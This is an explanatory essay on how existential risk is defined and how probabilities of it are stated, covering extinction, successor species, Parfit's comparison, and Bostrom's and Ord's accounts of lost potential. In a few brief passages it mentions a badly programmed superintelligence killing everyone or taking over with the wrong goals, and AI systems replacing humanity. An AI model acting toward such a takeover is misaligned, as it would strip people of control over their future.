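# Concepts of existential risk and the estimation of its probability

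## What an existential risk claim contains

An existential risk is the possibility of an event that would end humanity or do it comparably bad and lasting harm. Writers on the subject often state conclusions such as "There is a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe this century."

Novelists imagined the end of humanity in the early nineteenth century, and after 1945 scientists began to warn that nuclear weapons might cause it. The academic field is much younger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, according to a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. He used it for both the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential. The Future of Humanity Institute opened in Oxford in 2005 (it has since closed), and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in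 Cambridge in 2012. Philosophers did much of the early work, but many of the figures they use come from volcanologists, epidemiologists and climate scientists who would not say they study existential risk. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has required the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and to report to Congress every ten years.

The one-in-ten sentence resembles a weather forecast, but it has no definite meaning until the speaker has fixed six things:

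- which event counts as the catastrophe
- how severe it must be
- how long its effects must last
- the period in which it must happen
- what people will do in the meantime to prevent it
- what kind of probability "one in ten" is

Only the period appears in the sentence, and even that is loose.

### The event, its severity and its duration

A catastrophe is an event, and a risk is the possibility or probability of that event. Some authors in the field confuse the two. One model of pandemics arising from laboratory research gave each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this makes little sense, since any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction. The modellers presumably meant that one such pandemic in ten thousand would cause an existential catastrophe.

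Extinction risk is the risk that humanity and its descendants cease to exist. The standard example is an asteroid impact. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the possible causes, describes the ten-kilometre asteroid that struck Earth 66 million years ago. A similar impact now would threaten humanity with extinction, although some scholars expect that a few populations would survive.

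Existential risk is wider than extinction risk, because it includes outcomes that leave people alive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, so that most people who live afterwards have bad lives. She also lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction.

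Global catastrophic risk is the risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The Black Death is probably the best historical case. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020) that it killed a quarter to a half of Europe's people and perhaps one in ten people worldwide. European civilisation did not collapse, and Ord does not think the plague posed an existential risk.

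"Global catastrophe" and "existential risk" have no agreed definitions. Some authors call a disaster globally catastrophic if it kills 10 million people or does 10 trillion dollars of damage, while others require the death of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, at most about 5 per cent of those alive, so it meets only the first definition. Definitions of "existential risk" vary even more. The U.S. Code defines it as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which excludes a permanent world dictatorship. A civil servant using this definition and a philosopher using a broader one could therefore both estimate the risk at one in ten but mean different events.

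Severity matters even when the speaker has named a hazard, such as nuclear war. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), the risk analyst Seth Baum points out that every definition of existential catastrophe sets some minimum severity, so the probability of the catastrophe is the probability of passing that minimum. For a single hazard the calculation has two parts:

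P(existential catastrophe from nuclear war) = P(nuclear war) × P(the war passes the minimum severity, if it happens)

If, to use invented figures, there were a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war and a 5 per cent chance that such a war would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe, the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war would be 1 per cent. Estimating the chance of war means studying crises, accidents and weapons, whereas the chance that a war would be that severe depends on how well survivors would cope afterwards.

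Published figures often give only the probability of the hazard. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Baum took Beard and his colleagues to set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, and objected that most of the claims don't give the probability of passing it. A forum commentary on Baum's paper notes that the minimum may be hard to locate. Nobody knows whether the survivors would eventually rebuild if every state collapsed and 99 per cent of people died.

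Duration is separate from severity. Extinction is permanent, but a collapse or a dictatorship could be dreadful and still end. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a civilisation might stay collapsed for centuries while recovery remained possible, and that its failure to recover by some date would not prove the loss permanent. People who call a loss "existential" normally mean that it is permanent. A claim that also counts losses lasting several hundred years is weaker, so its probability should be higher.

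### The time horizon and the assumed effort

"This century" might mean before the end of 2100 or within the next hundred years, and the difference matters. Suppose the hazard rate is constant, meaning that the probability of the catastrophe in any year, given that it has not yet happened, stays the same. A 10 per cent risk over a hundred years then implies a 7.5 per cent risk over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 (1 − 0.9^0.74 ≈ 0.075) and a 65 per cent risk over a thousand years (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65).

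The estimate also depends on which event has to fall within the period. Greenhouse gases emitted this century might commit the world to a disaster in a later one. Ord dates such a catastrophe by its point of no return, so it can fall within his hundred years even if its worst effects come later. Someone who counted only completed disasters would report a lower figure from the same climate model.

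An existential risk claim also depends on an assumption about what people will do about the danger. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing the risk about as much as they did when the analyst assessed it. They suspect that this usually overstates the danger because it leaves out future technology and policy, though they add that economic growth can make global systems more fragile and raise the risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord instead allowed for the efforts he expected humanity to make, and wrote that his figures would otherwise have been substantially higher. Both choices are valid, since a business-as-usual figure estimates the risk a government faces if it does nothing new, while Ord's figure is a forecast of what will happen.

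A forecast of existential risk can also change that risk. If a high estimate frightens people into action, the catastrophe becomes less likely, but the estimate may still have been reasonable when its author made it.

### Three notions of probability

"Probability" can mean an observed frequency. If someone tosses a coin a thousand times and counts 503 heads, the observed frequency of heads is 0.503, a fact about those past tosses.

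If she tosses the coin again, it has an objective chance of one half of landing heads, because it is symmetrical and she tosses it fairly. That chance depends on the coin and how she tosses it, and would be the same if nobody had ever kept count or held an opinion.

Finally, suppose the coin has landed and her hand covers it. The result is settled, but a friend who has not seen it should still be only half confident of heads. This is probability as degree of belief. A gambler who feels sure that heads is "due" has a higher degree of belief than the friend, but the evidence does not support it. Philosophers use "evidential probability" for how strongly a given body of evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. If the friend glimpses the underside of the coin, the evidential probability of heads changes, although the coin has not moved.

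The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) classifies the meanings of probability slightly differently. It separates personal confidence from evidential support, and it treats frequency as one theory of what physical probability is. These differences matter to specialists, but the coin example is enough for understanding most claims about existential risk.

Frequency is of little direct use in estimating the probability of human extinction, because extinction has never happened. Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, remarked that apocalyptic predictions cannot be tested by experiment more than once. Analysts can count asteroid strikes or eruptions, but they need further assumptions to estimate the probability of extinction from those counts.

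The probability in an existential risk claim may be an objective chance. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves suggests that the chance of war could have been a fact about the political situation, just as a one-half chance of heads is a fact about a fair coin, even if the laws of physics fix every outcome in advance. But it is hard to find out what that chance was, because the absence of war is compatible with both Kennedy's odds and much lower ones.

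In practice, most published estimates of existential risk are degrees of belief, so a figure such as "one in ten" summarizes someone's reasoning and can be no better than that reasoning. Beard and colleagues say that the Bayesian approach dominates the field. Under this approach, an analyst starts from a prior probability and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Beard and colleagues add that anyone who offers such an estimate should explain the reasons for it, so that others can dispute them.

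### Expected value

Many people want the probability because they want to know how much effort the risk deserves. The usual tool is expected value: multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, then add the results. Let a future after the catastrophe be worth 0 and a future without it be worth 100. With a risk of 10 per cent, and then of 9 per cent, the sums are:

(0.10 × 0) + (0.90 × 100) = 90  
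(0.09 × 0) + (0.91 × 100) = 91

Reducing existential risk by one percentage point gains one hundredth of the value of a good future. If that future could hold trillions of happy lives, one hundredth of it is an enormous amount, which is why some philosophers rank existential risk among the world's top priorities.

The 0 and the 100 come from an axiology, which is a theory of which outcomes are better than which. If an axiology adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is a vast loss. Greaves notes that this may not be so under an axiology that gives far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and its adherents might consider a permanent dictatorship much worse than extinction. More evidence about asteroids or viruses would not settle this disagreement.

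### Two forecasters who agree on every fact

Consider two invented forecasters, Tomas and Mira. They have read the same evidence and hold the same view of the next hundred years. If people make no more effort than they do today, both expect:

- an 8 per cent chance of a collapse of civilisation that lasts three centuries and then ends in recovery
- a 4 per cent chance of a permanent world dictatorship
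- a 2 per cent chance of a collapse from which survivors never recover
- a 2 per cent chance of extinction

They treat these outcomes as mutually exclusive. They also agree that three quarters of the extinction risk falls before the end of 2100, and both expect governments to adopt new safeguards that will halve it.

A journalist asks each of them for the probability of existential catastrophe this century. Tomas counts all four outcomes and answers 16 per cent. The table starts from his answer and replaces his choices with Mira's, one row at a time.

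| What the speaker fixes | Tomas | Mira | Figure after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three centuries or more | Permanent | 8% |
| Event | Physical destruction or dictatorship | Physical destruction only | 4% |
| Severity | Civilisation collapses | Every human dies | 2% |
| Time horizon | Next hundred years | To the end of 2100 | 1.5% |
| Preventive effort | Today's level | Expected new safeguards | 0.75% |
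| Kind of probability | Degree of belief | Objective chance | 0.5% or 1% |

In the last row, both forecasters think the true chance is either 0.5 or 1 per cent, and they find the two equally likely. Either forecaster wouldive the average, 0.75 per cent, as a degree of belief. Mira gives both values because she wants to report the chance itself and does not know which value is right.

Tomas and Mira agree about what is going to happen, but the journalist now has one answer of 16 per cent and another of 1 per cent or less, and will probably write that experts are deeply divided. Averaging the two answers would not help, because the result would answer neither Tomas's question nor Mira's. Sienicki and Sienicki state the general rule that estimates with different endpoints, horizons or conditions cannot go directly into one combined figure. Real forecasters also disagree about facts, but no one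 can tell how much of the gap between their estimates is factual until they have fixed all six things.

The longest-running disputes are about what should count as the catastrophe. Some writers restrict it to extinction, while others define it as the loss of humanity's potential or of the future's expected value. Critics of all three definitions would rather grade futures by how good they are, or study what makes societies vulnerable. The choice affects whether anyone could know that a loss was permanent, what researchers can learn about its probability from the past record, models and expert judgement, and how far decisions can rely on the resulting estimate.

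## Existential catastrophe as human extinction

The narrowest definition of existential catastrophe limits it to human extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) phrase this definition as "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". They go on to argue for a wider definition, but find this one attractive because extinction is a natural place to draw a line and people readily understand the word, whereas "existential risk" is jargon. They recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that term will do.

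Extinction is also easy to define. The philosopher Finneron-Burns notes in *'Humanity'* that, on the ordinary biological definition, humanity would become extinct when the last human died, just as the dodo did when the last dodo died. A forecaster who asks whether any humans will be alive in 2100 doesn't need a theory of what makes a life good or a threshold for the collapse of civilisation. The word "extinction" specifies three of the six things that a claim about existential risk can leave open: the event, its severity and its duration.

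Extinction is a demanding standard. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a disaster could kill billions of people and still fall short of extinction, and that a last generation unable to have children would not be extinct until its members had died. People live all over the world, and some rely very little on modern infrastructure. Anyone who argues that a hazard could cause extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the survivors, as well as what would destroy their institutions.

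### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

Greaves starts with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and revises it wherever it gives the wrong result.

Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the heat death of the universe will leave no usable energy. Extinction at that physical limit would give nobody a reason to act differently now, so Greaves counts only premature extinction. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, instead calls extinction premature if it comes before "technological maturity", the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. A civilisation that died out a thousand years after reaching this point would have died early by the physical standard but not by Bostrom's. Forecasters of the present century can mostly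 ignore the difference, since extinction before 2100 would almost certainly be premature by both standards.

The word "species" is also a problem. *Homo sapiens* might evolve until biologists classed its descendants as a new species, which need not be a loss. Humans might also give way to genetically enhanced successors, artificial intelligence or a competitor species. Greaves thinks that even this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the newcomers have the two qualities that make human extinction a greater loss than the extinction of other animals. These are sentience, since humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being, and intelligence, which has allowed humans to raise their numbers and living standards and gives them alone a realistic prospect of settling space. She therefore replaces "human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth".

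That wording would wrongly include a case in which Earth became uninhabitable after humans had built equally good settlements on other planets. Where people live has no moral importance in itself. Deleting "on Earth" would exclude too much, because the death of every human and every descendant of humans would not count if unrelated aliens survived in some distant part of the universe. Greaves is interested in how much value the event destroys, and the aliens' survival restores none of it. She arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

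The repaired definition is better, but it now depends on moral theory. Greaves chose intelligence and sentience because she thinks they matter, and someone who valued the human species for its own sake would have stopped revising the definition sooner. Once the terms are chosen, whether they apply is a factual question, though it may be hard to answer. For example, there is no agreed test for whether a machine is sentient.

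"Earth-originating" also covers intelligent species that are not descended from humans. If humans died out and another mammal evolved intelligence tens of millions of years later, intelligent life from Earth would exist again. Bostrom thinks this is far from certain to happen, and less likely if the disaster also killed the great apes. Convergence Analysis prefers to refer to humanity or its descendants, so that the emergence of such a species would not count as humanity's survival.

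### Which successors count

Bostrom and Ord both define humanity broadly. Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, because he sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species corresponds to what people have reason to value. He adds that permanently ruling out any radical change in human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord writes that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

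Finneron-Burns disagrees. If everyone transferred their mind to a computer that reproduces the workings of the brain, and these uploaded minds went on making discoveries, enjoying art and living well after the last human body had died, she would say that humanity had gone extinct. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and suggests that it may matter to people that their own kind does these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. She also notes that the opposite view can lead to conclusions like that of the philosopher Derek Shiller, who has argued that people should engineer their own extinction to free resources for artificial minds with better lives.

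Her definition, however, lacks the clear boundary that made extinction an attractive criterion. She concludes that humanity is over in three cases where people are still alive: a man and a woman survive a catastrophe but cannot rebuild the population, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and every human life is wretched. A forecaster using her definition would have to decide how much reason or flourishing is enough for humanity to continue.

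Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, traces disagreements about which successors would count as human survival to people's reasons for caring about survival. Someone who wants to conserve the valuable things that already exist will probably count only successors who resemble present people in body and mind. Someone who cares about which values will govern the future may accept very alien successors, as long as they became alien for the right reasons.

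The question has recently moved beyond philosophy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes growing support for letting AIs succeed humanity, and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism to defeat the "AI successionists".

### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument that extinction would be uniquely bad comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater loss was between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he believed the loss between 99 and 100 per cent was very much greater.

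His reason was the length of the future. Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so extinction might cut off nearly all of its history. Bostrom puts a number on this by supposing that a billion people could live on Earth sustainably for that long. If a life lasts about a century, the sum is:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

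A war that killed 99 per cent of people would kill about 8 billion and leave about 80 million alive. The future lives outnumber everyone now alive by more than a million to one.

Parfit also considered people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness. They may care most about science, art and progress towards a just world. Extinction would be extremely bad on their view too, because the highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries.

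The comparison depends on the survivors of the 99 per cent war recovering. Let V be the value of the long future and r the chance that the survivors regain it. Treat a future without recovery as worth nothing by comparison, and ignore the deaths in the war itself, which are tiny next to V. The losses are then:

from peace to the 99 per cent war: (1 − r) × V  
from the 99 per cent war to extinction: r × V

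Going from a war that kills 99% of people to extinction is a greater loss than going from peace to that war only if r, the probability that the survivors would rebuild, is above one half. The loss from extinction is nine times as great if r is 0.9, and 99 times as great if r is 0.99. Someone who thinks the survivors would probably never rebuild could therefore accept Parfit's view of the value of the future and still reject his ranking.

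Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked samples of the British and American public a version of his question in which the lesser disaster kills 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Among those who ranked peace best and extinction worst, only 23 per cent of the British and 19 per cent of the Americans judged the difference between the lesser disaster and extinction to be greater than the difference between peace and the lesser disaster. Using 80 per cent should have made Parfit's answer easier to give, since extinction then kills a further fifth of humanity and the survivors of the lesser disaster have a better chance of recovery.

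Schubert and colleagues think people were concentrating on the victims. When the disaster left people sterile instead of killing them, the share giving Parfit's answer rose to 47 per cent among the British and 29 per cent among Americans, though the American rise was not statistically significant. When the question described a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", 77 per cent of the British and 67 per cent of the Americans gave Parfit's answer. This suggests that many people give the opposite answer because they aren't thinking about the distant future or don't expect it to be so good, not because they reject his values.

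### Whether extinction would be bad

Parfit thought that the death of the last person would be far worse than the deaths before it, because the whole future would disappear at that moment. Some philosophers reject this value judgment. They distinguish going extinct, a process in which people may suffer, grieve and die early, from being extinct, the state that follows, and they think that this state adds nothing bad, since nobody is left to miss anything. Both sides can agree that a nuclear war would be terrible, but they would disagree about a world in which everyone freely chose not to have children and lived out a contented life.

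Finneron-Burns argues on contractualist grounds that preventing future people from being born is not what makes extinction wrong. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Existing people can object to pain, early death and psychological trauma, but on her view people who never exist cannot object to anything. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, find a similar argument in the philosopher Johann Frick's work, and reply to both that merely possible people may have a claim to exist.

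Other doubts come from "person-affecting" views, which hold that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. A related belief is the procreation asymmetry: adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy life does not make it better. This can seem to make extinction desirable, because any large future will contain some miserable lives, and the happy ones would not make up for them.

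Mogensen shows that the conclusion does not follow. He compares outcomes for two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, and gives each person's lifetime welfare as a number:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, because the same two people share a larger total equally. The unequal pair is not worse than Afryea alone, because it only adds a life worth living. So the equal pair is not worse than Afryea alone. Yet Afryea has one unit less welfare in the equal pair than alone, which is bad, and the only other change is Beom-seok's worthwhile life, which believers in the asymmetry regard as neutral. They must therefore accept that a neutral addition can cancel out something bad. If so, the happy people of the future may cancel out the miserable ones, and the argument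 for extinction fails.

Mogensen points out that if happy lives can cancel out bad things, they could also cancel out good things, including whatever else might make humanity's continued existence worthwhile. Believers in the asymmetry may therefore be unable to say that extinction would be worse than survival.

In 1958 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that negative utilitarians, who rank outcomes by how much suffering they contain, would have to approve of a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen responds that this argument is incomplete, since animals would go on suffering after people had gone. Negative utilitarianism does seem to imply that it would be better if every creature with welfare disappeared, but the case for human extinction alone would need a further argument. He adds that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously.

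The effects on animals may determine whether human extinction would be bad, even for people who give happiness as much weight as suffering. The philosopher Todd May argued in 2018 that humans torment so many animals that the desirability of human extinction deserves serious thought. American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, and many people believe that such birds' lives are not worth living. The effect on wild animals is harder to judge. Mogensen cites an average fall of 28 per cent in the numbers of land vertebrates over forty years. This is a loss if their lives are worth living, but could be a gain if they are not. Other species might also need human technology to survive when the Sun becomes too bright, in about a billion years.

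### What the account means for estimates

People can disagree about how bad extinction would be and still estimate the same probability for it. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if some theories of value would make it relatively benign, because badness is not part of his definition. Parfit and a negative utilitarian could read the same studies of engineered viruses, consider the same record of human survival, and agree on a 1 per cent chance that a pandemic will kill everyone this century. They would disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. Under evaluative definitions, which cover any event about as bad as extinction, estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe also requires judging how bad different events would be.

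The values of people who could cause or prevent extinction affect its probability, since someone who welcomes a successor to humanity may take less care to keep humans alive. But an analyst can study those values without sharing them.

The successor question is different, because there the analyst's own values help to decide which outcomes count. Suppose a forecaster sees a 2 per cent chance that all intelligent life from Earth will be dead by 2100, and a further 3 per cent chance that humans will be gone but AI systems will carry on. She thinks it equally likely that these systems would or would not be sentient. Her forecast yields three different figures:

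| What has to survive | Probability of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 5% |
| Intelligent, sentient life from Earth | 3.5% |
| Intelligent life from Earth, sentient or not | 2% |

Mogensen observes that the definitions are more likely to coincide for nearer dates. They coincide for asteroids and pandemics because neither would leave a successor. They differ for anyone who thinks that AI could replace humanity within decades. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore say that an assessment allowing for successors must define continuity with humanity and reclassify its outcomes accordingly.

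### A regime that ends in extinction

Cotton-Barratt and Ord test the narrow account with a case they call Example A. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years. Then a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming is impossible for decades, and nobody survives.

The narrow account treats the eruption as the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this is the wrong event, because the takeover did the worst of the damage and something was bound to kill off humanity afterward. The choice of event affects estimates. If the regime took power in 2080 and the volcano erupted in 5080, a forecaster estimating extinction risk for this century would be right to exclude the takeover. A government that cared only about that estimate would have no reason to resist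 the regime.

Defenders of the extinction definition could call the takeover a disaster of some other kind and keep "existential" for threats to existence. Greaves has some sympathy with this as a point about words, but she replies that people who worry about such regimes would still need to define the wider concept, whatever they called it.

A defender of the narrow account might instead date extinction from its point of no return, as Ord does with climate disasters. The takeover would then count as the catastrophe, because from that day humanity was certain to die out early. But this works only because the volcano happens to kill everyone. If the regime had stored enough food to outlast the ash and ruled for as long as physics allowed, humanity would not have died out early. Under the narrow account, there would then be no catastrophe, although far more people would have lived and died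 under the regime.

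## Existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential

Most writers on existential risk would call the everlasting regime a catastrophe because of what it prevents. Greaves notes that most of the literature defines existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, meaning roughly what its future could still become. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord wrote the two best-known versions of this definition.

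### Bostrom's first scheme

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, starts from ordinary risks. He describes each by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity make a grid, which he fills with examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
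| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A risk can be terminal without killing anyone if it would do irreversible damage that radically reduces people's "potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". Examples are a lifetime prison sentence or severe, permanent brain injury for one person, and permanent enslavement for a whole people. An existential risk is terminal for all of humankind. It would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom counts it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

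He then divides existential risks into four classes, with names taken from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang and from the title of a book on relativity. Three of the classes are defined in terms of "posthumanity", his term for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and longer lives than people have now.

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden accident or attack, such as the release of an engineered virus.
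- In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity. The survivors of a collapse might find, for instance, that their ancestors had already used up the coal and oil that were easy to reach.
- In a shriek, posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realizes very little of what was possible and desirable. One person's mind, copied onto a computer, might make itself superhumanly intelligent and arrange the world to suit itself.
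- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things that made it valuable, perhaps because competition eliminates anyone who spends resources on unproductive activities.

These are classes of outcome, so one hazard can lead to more than one of them. A badly programmed superintelligence causes a bang if it kills everyone and a shriek if it takes over and pursues the wrong goals. A world government causes a crunch if it permanently stops technological progress, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and a shriek if it has posthuman technology but allows few of the good things it could provide.

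Bostrom admits that nobody can say which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, and he leaves that question open. In one of his examples, a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would be a shriek if a desirable future had to include most people alive today, because nearly all of them would have died by then.

### The revised classes and technological maturity

Bostrom revised the scheme in a 2013 paper in *Global Policy*. There he defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". ÓhÉigeartaigh still used this wording in a 2025 review.

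The old grid expressed duration only through the word "terminal". The new grid adds two levels of scope beyond "global". A trans-generational risk affects many generations, and a pan-generational risk affects all or almost all future generations. To count as existential, a risk must be both pan-generational and "crushing", meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life.

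Bostrom also replaced the four classes:

| Class (2013) | What happens | Subclasses | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | None | Bangs |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse | Crunches |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Unconsummated realization, ephemeral realization | Shrieks, some whimpers |
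| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them permanently | None | Other whimpers |

Stagnation can take several forms. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. On a plateau, progress levels off far below technological maturity, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks it. Recurrent collapse is an extremely long series of collapses and recoveries. Bostrom finds it hard to explain, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every civilisation that arose but never strong enough to wipe out humanity. The longer the period considered, the more likely it is that some civilisation reaches maturity or collapses permanently.

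A flawed realization can be either unconsummated or ephemeral. In an unconsummated realization, humanity never puts its mature technology to good use. Bostrom's example is a rich and capable civilization of machines that have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth. An ephemeral realization begins well but is bound to degenerate, for instance because humanity has permanently split into competing factions.

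The main change is that the dividing line is now technological maturity, a level of capability, rather than posthumanity, a society of enhanced beings. A civilisation can be mature without using all of its capabilities, provided it could develop them quickly if it chose. A civilisation whose members could enhance themselves but preferred their present bodies would therefore qualify. Bostrom draws the line here because a mature civilisation could settle space and would use matter and energy far more efficiently, which would let it produce much more of whatever is valuable.

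The new division also splits the old category of "whimpers" in two. If a civilisation reaches maturity with faults that doom it, such as a wasteful race to colonise space, its decline counts as ephemeral realization. If hostile aliens destroy a civilisation that had started out well, that counts as subsequent ruination. Bostrom thinks people today can do little about subsequent ruination except try to reach maturity in good condition.

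He also changed his mind about whether an existential catastrophe has to be bad. In 2002 he wrote that if it were better not to exist, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. He later dropped that exception and added that even a bad catastrophe might be worth accepting if it prevented a worse one.

Bostrom says that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination need a value judgement. A forecaster could therefore, in principle, estimate the chance of the first two classes without deciding what makes a future good. But choosing those criteria required a value judgement. A contented world that kept roughly today's technology for a billion years, until the Sun made Earth uninhabitable, would meet Bostrom's criteria for permanent stagnation and so count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who sees little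 value in space settlement or enhanced minds would call it a success.

### Ord's definition

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He does not mention extinction separately because extinction destroys that potential.

In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord describes humanity's potential as what humans can achieve through "the combined actions of each and every human". The value of this potential includes the effects on animals and other creatures, so the focus on humanity does not mean that only humans matter. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. If they fail, the capacity to push the world towards what is best or just will vanish with them.

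"Losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures," Ord writes in *The Precipice*, and he sorts catastrophes by what becomes permanent:

- extinction, a world without humans
- unrecoverable collapse, a world without civilisation
- unrecoverable dystopia, a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form that has little or no value

This is simpler than Bostrom's scheme, and a forecaster can use it without deciding what the highest possible level of technology would be. But the third type is broader than its name suggests. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", which people bring about because they want it. They might permanently establish a single fundamentalist religion, or replace themselves with machines without realizing that the machines feel nothing. Ord adds that if humanity's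 potential greatly exceeds its present state, making that state permanent would be an existential catastrophe. An irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress could make it permanent.

He concedes that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe because it falls far short of the best. He replies by comparing this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the long-term result may be catastrophic. The comparison is persuasive up to a point. An uneducated child grows up into someone who could have had a better life, whereas the people born into a stagnant world might never have existed in a more advanced one. Anyone with a person-affecting view will find the child's case much clearer than humanity's.

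Ord says he made "a deliberate choice" not to define how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. He considers two ways of doing so in a note but does not commit to either. One advantage is that people with different moral views can share his definition of existential catastrophe. They can agree that destroying humanity's potential would be a catastrophe while disagreeing about whether a future spent entirely on Earth would fulfil that potential.

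Bostrom also argues that humanity's potential is worth protecting even before people settle what it is for. Present ideas about value may be confused, so it is worth preserving humanity's ability to improve them and act on the improved ideas. He imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, making it would carry an existential risk, because they might choose a future that looked ideal but was in fact dismal.

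### Why a permanent tyranny belongs with extinction

Extinction and permanent tyranny are both existential catastrophes because each involves the loss of humanity's potential. Before either event, a great many good futures are open to humanity, and afterwards hardly any are. This is true even though extinction leaves no people, while a permanent tyranny may leave billions, along with busy cities and advanced science. Bostrom makes the same connection for an individual by putting life imprisonment beside death in his grid.

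The explanation also better identifies when a catastrophe occurs. In the case of the regime and the supervolcano, it places the catastrophe at the takeover in 2080, when humanity loses its chance of a better future, rather than at the eruption, when almost nothing is left to lose. A government that wants to protect humanity's potential therefore has a reason to resist the takeover. The takeover would still be the catastrophe if the regime had stored enough food to outlast the ash.

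A third merit is that the account distinguishes existential catastrophes from disasters that are dreadful but temporary. A tyranny that fell after ten years could cause more suffering than a sudden, painless extinction, yet leave humanity's long-term prospects much as they were. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, which recommends maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, relies on this sharp distinction. The account leaves open whether people living under a tyranny could know if it was temporary.

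### What "potential" could mean

All of this holds only if a permanent tyranny would destroy humanity's potential, which depends on what "potential" means. Greaves examines three readings of the term.

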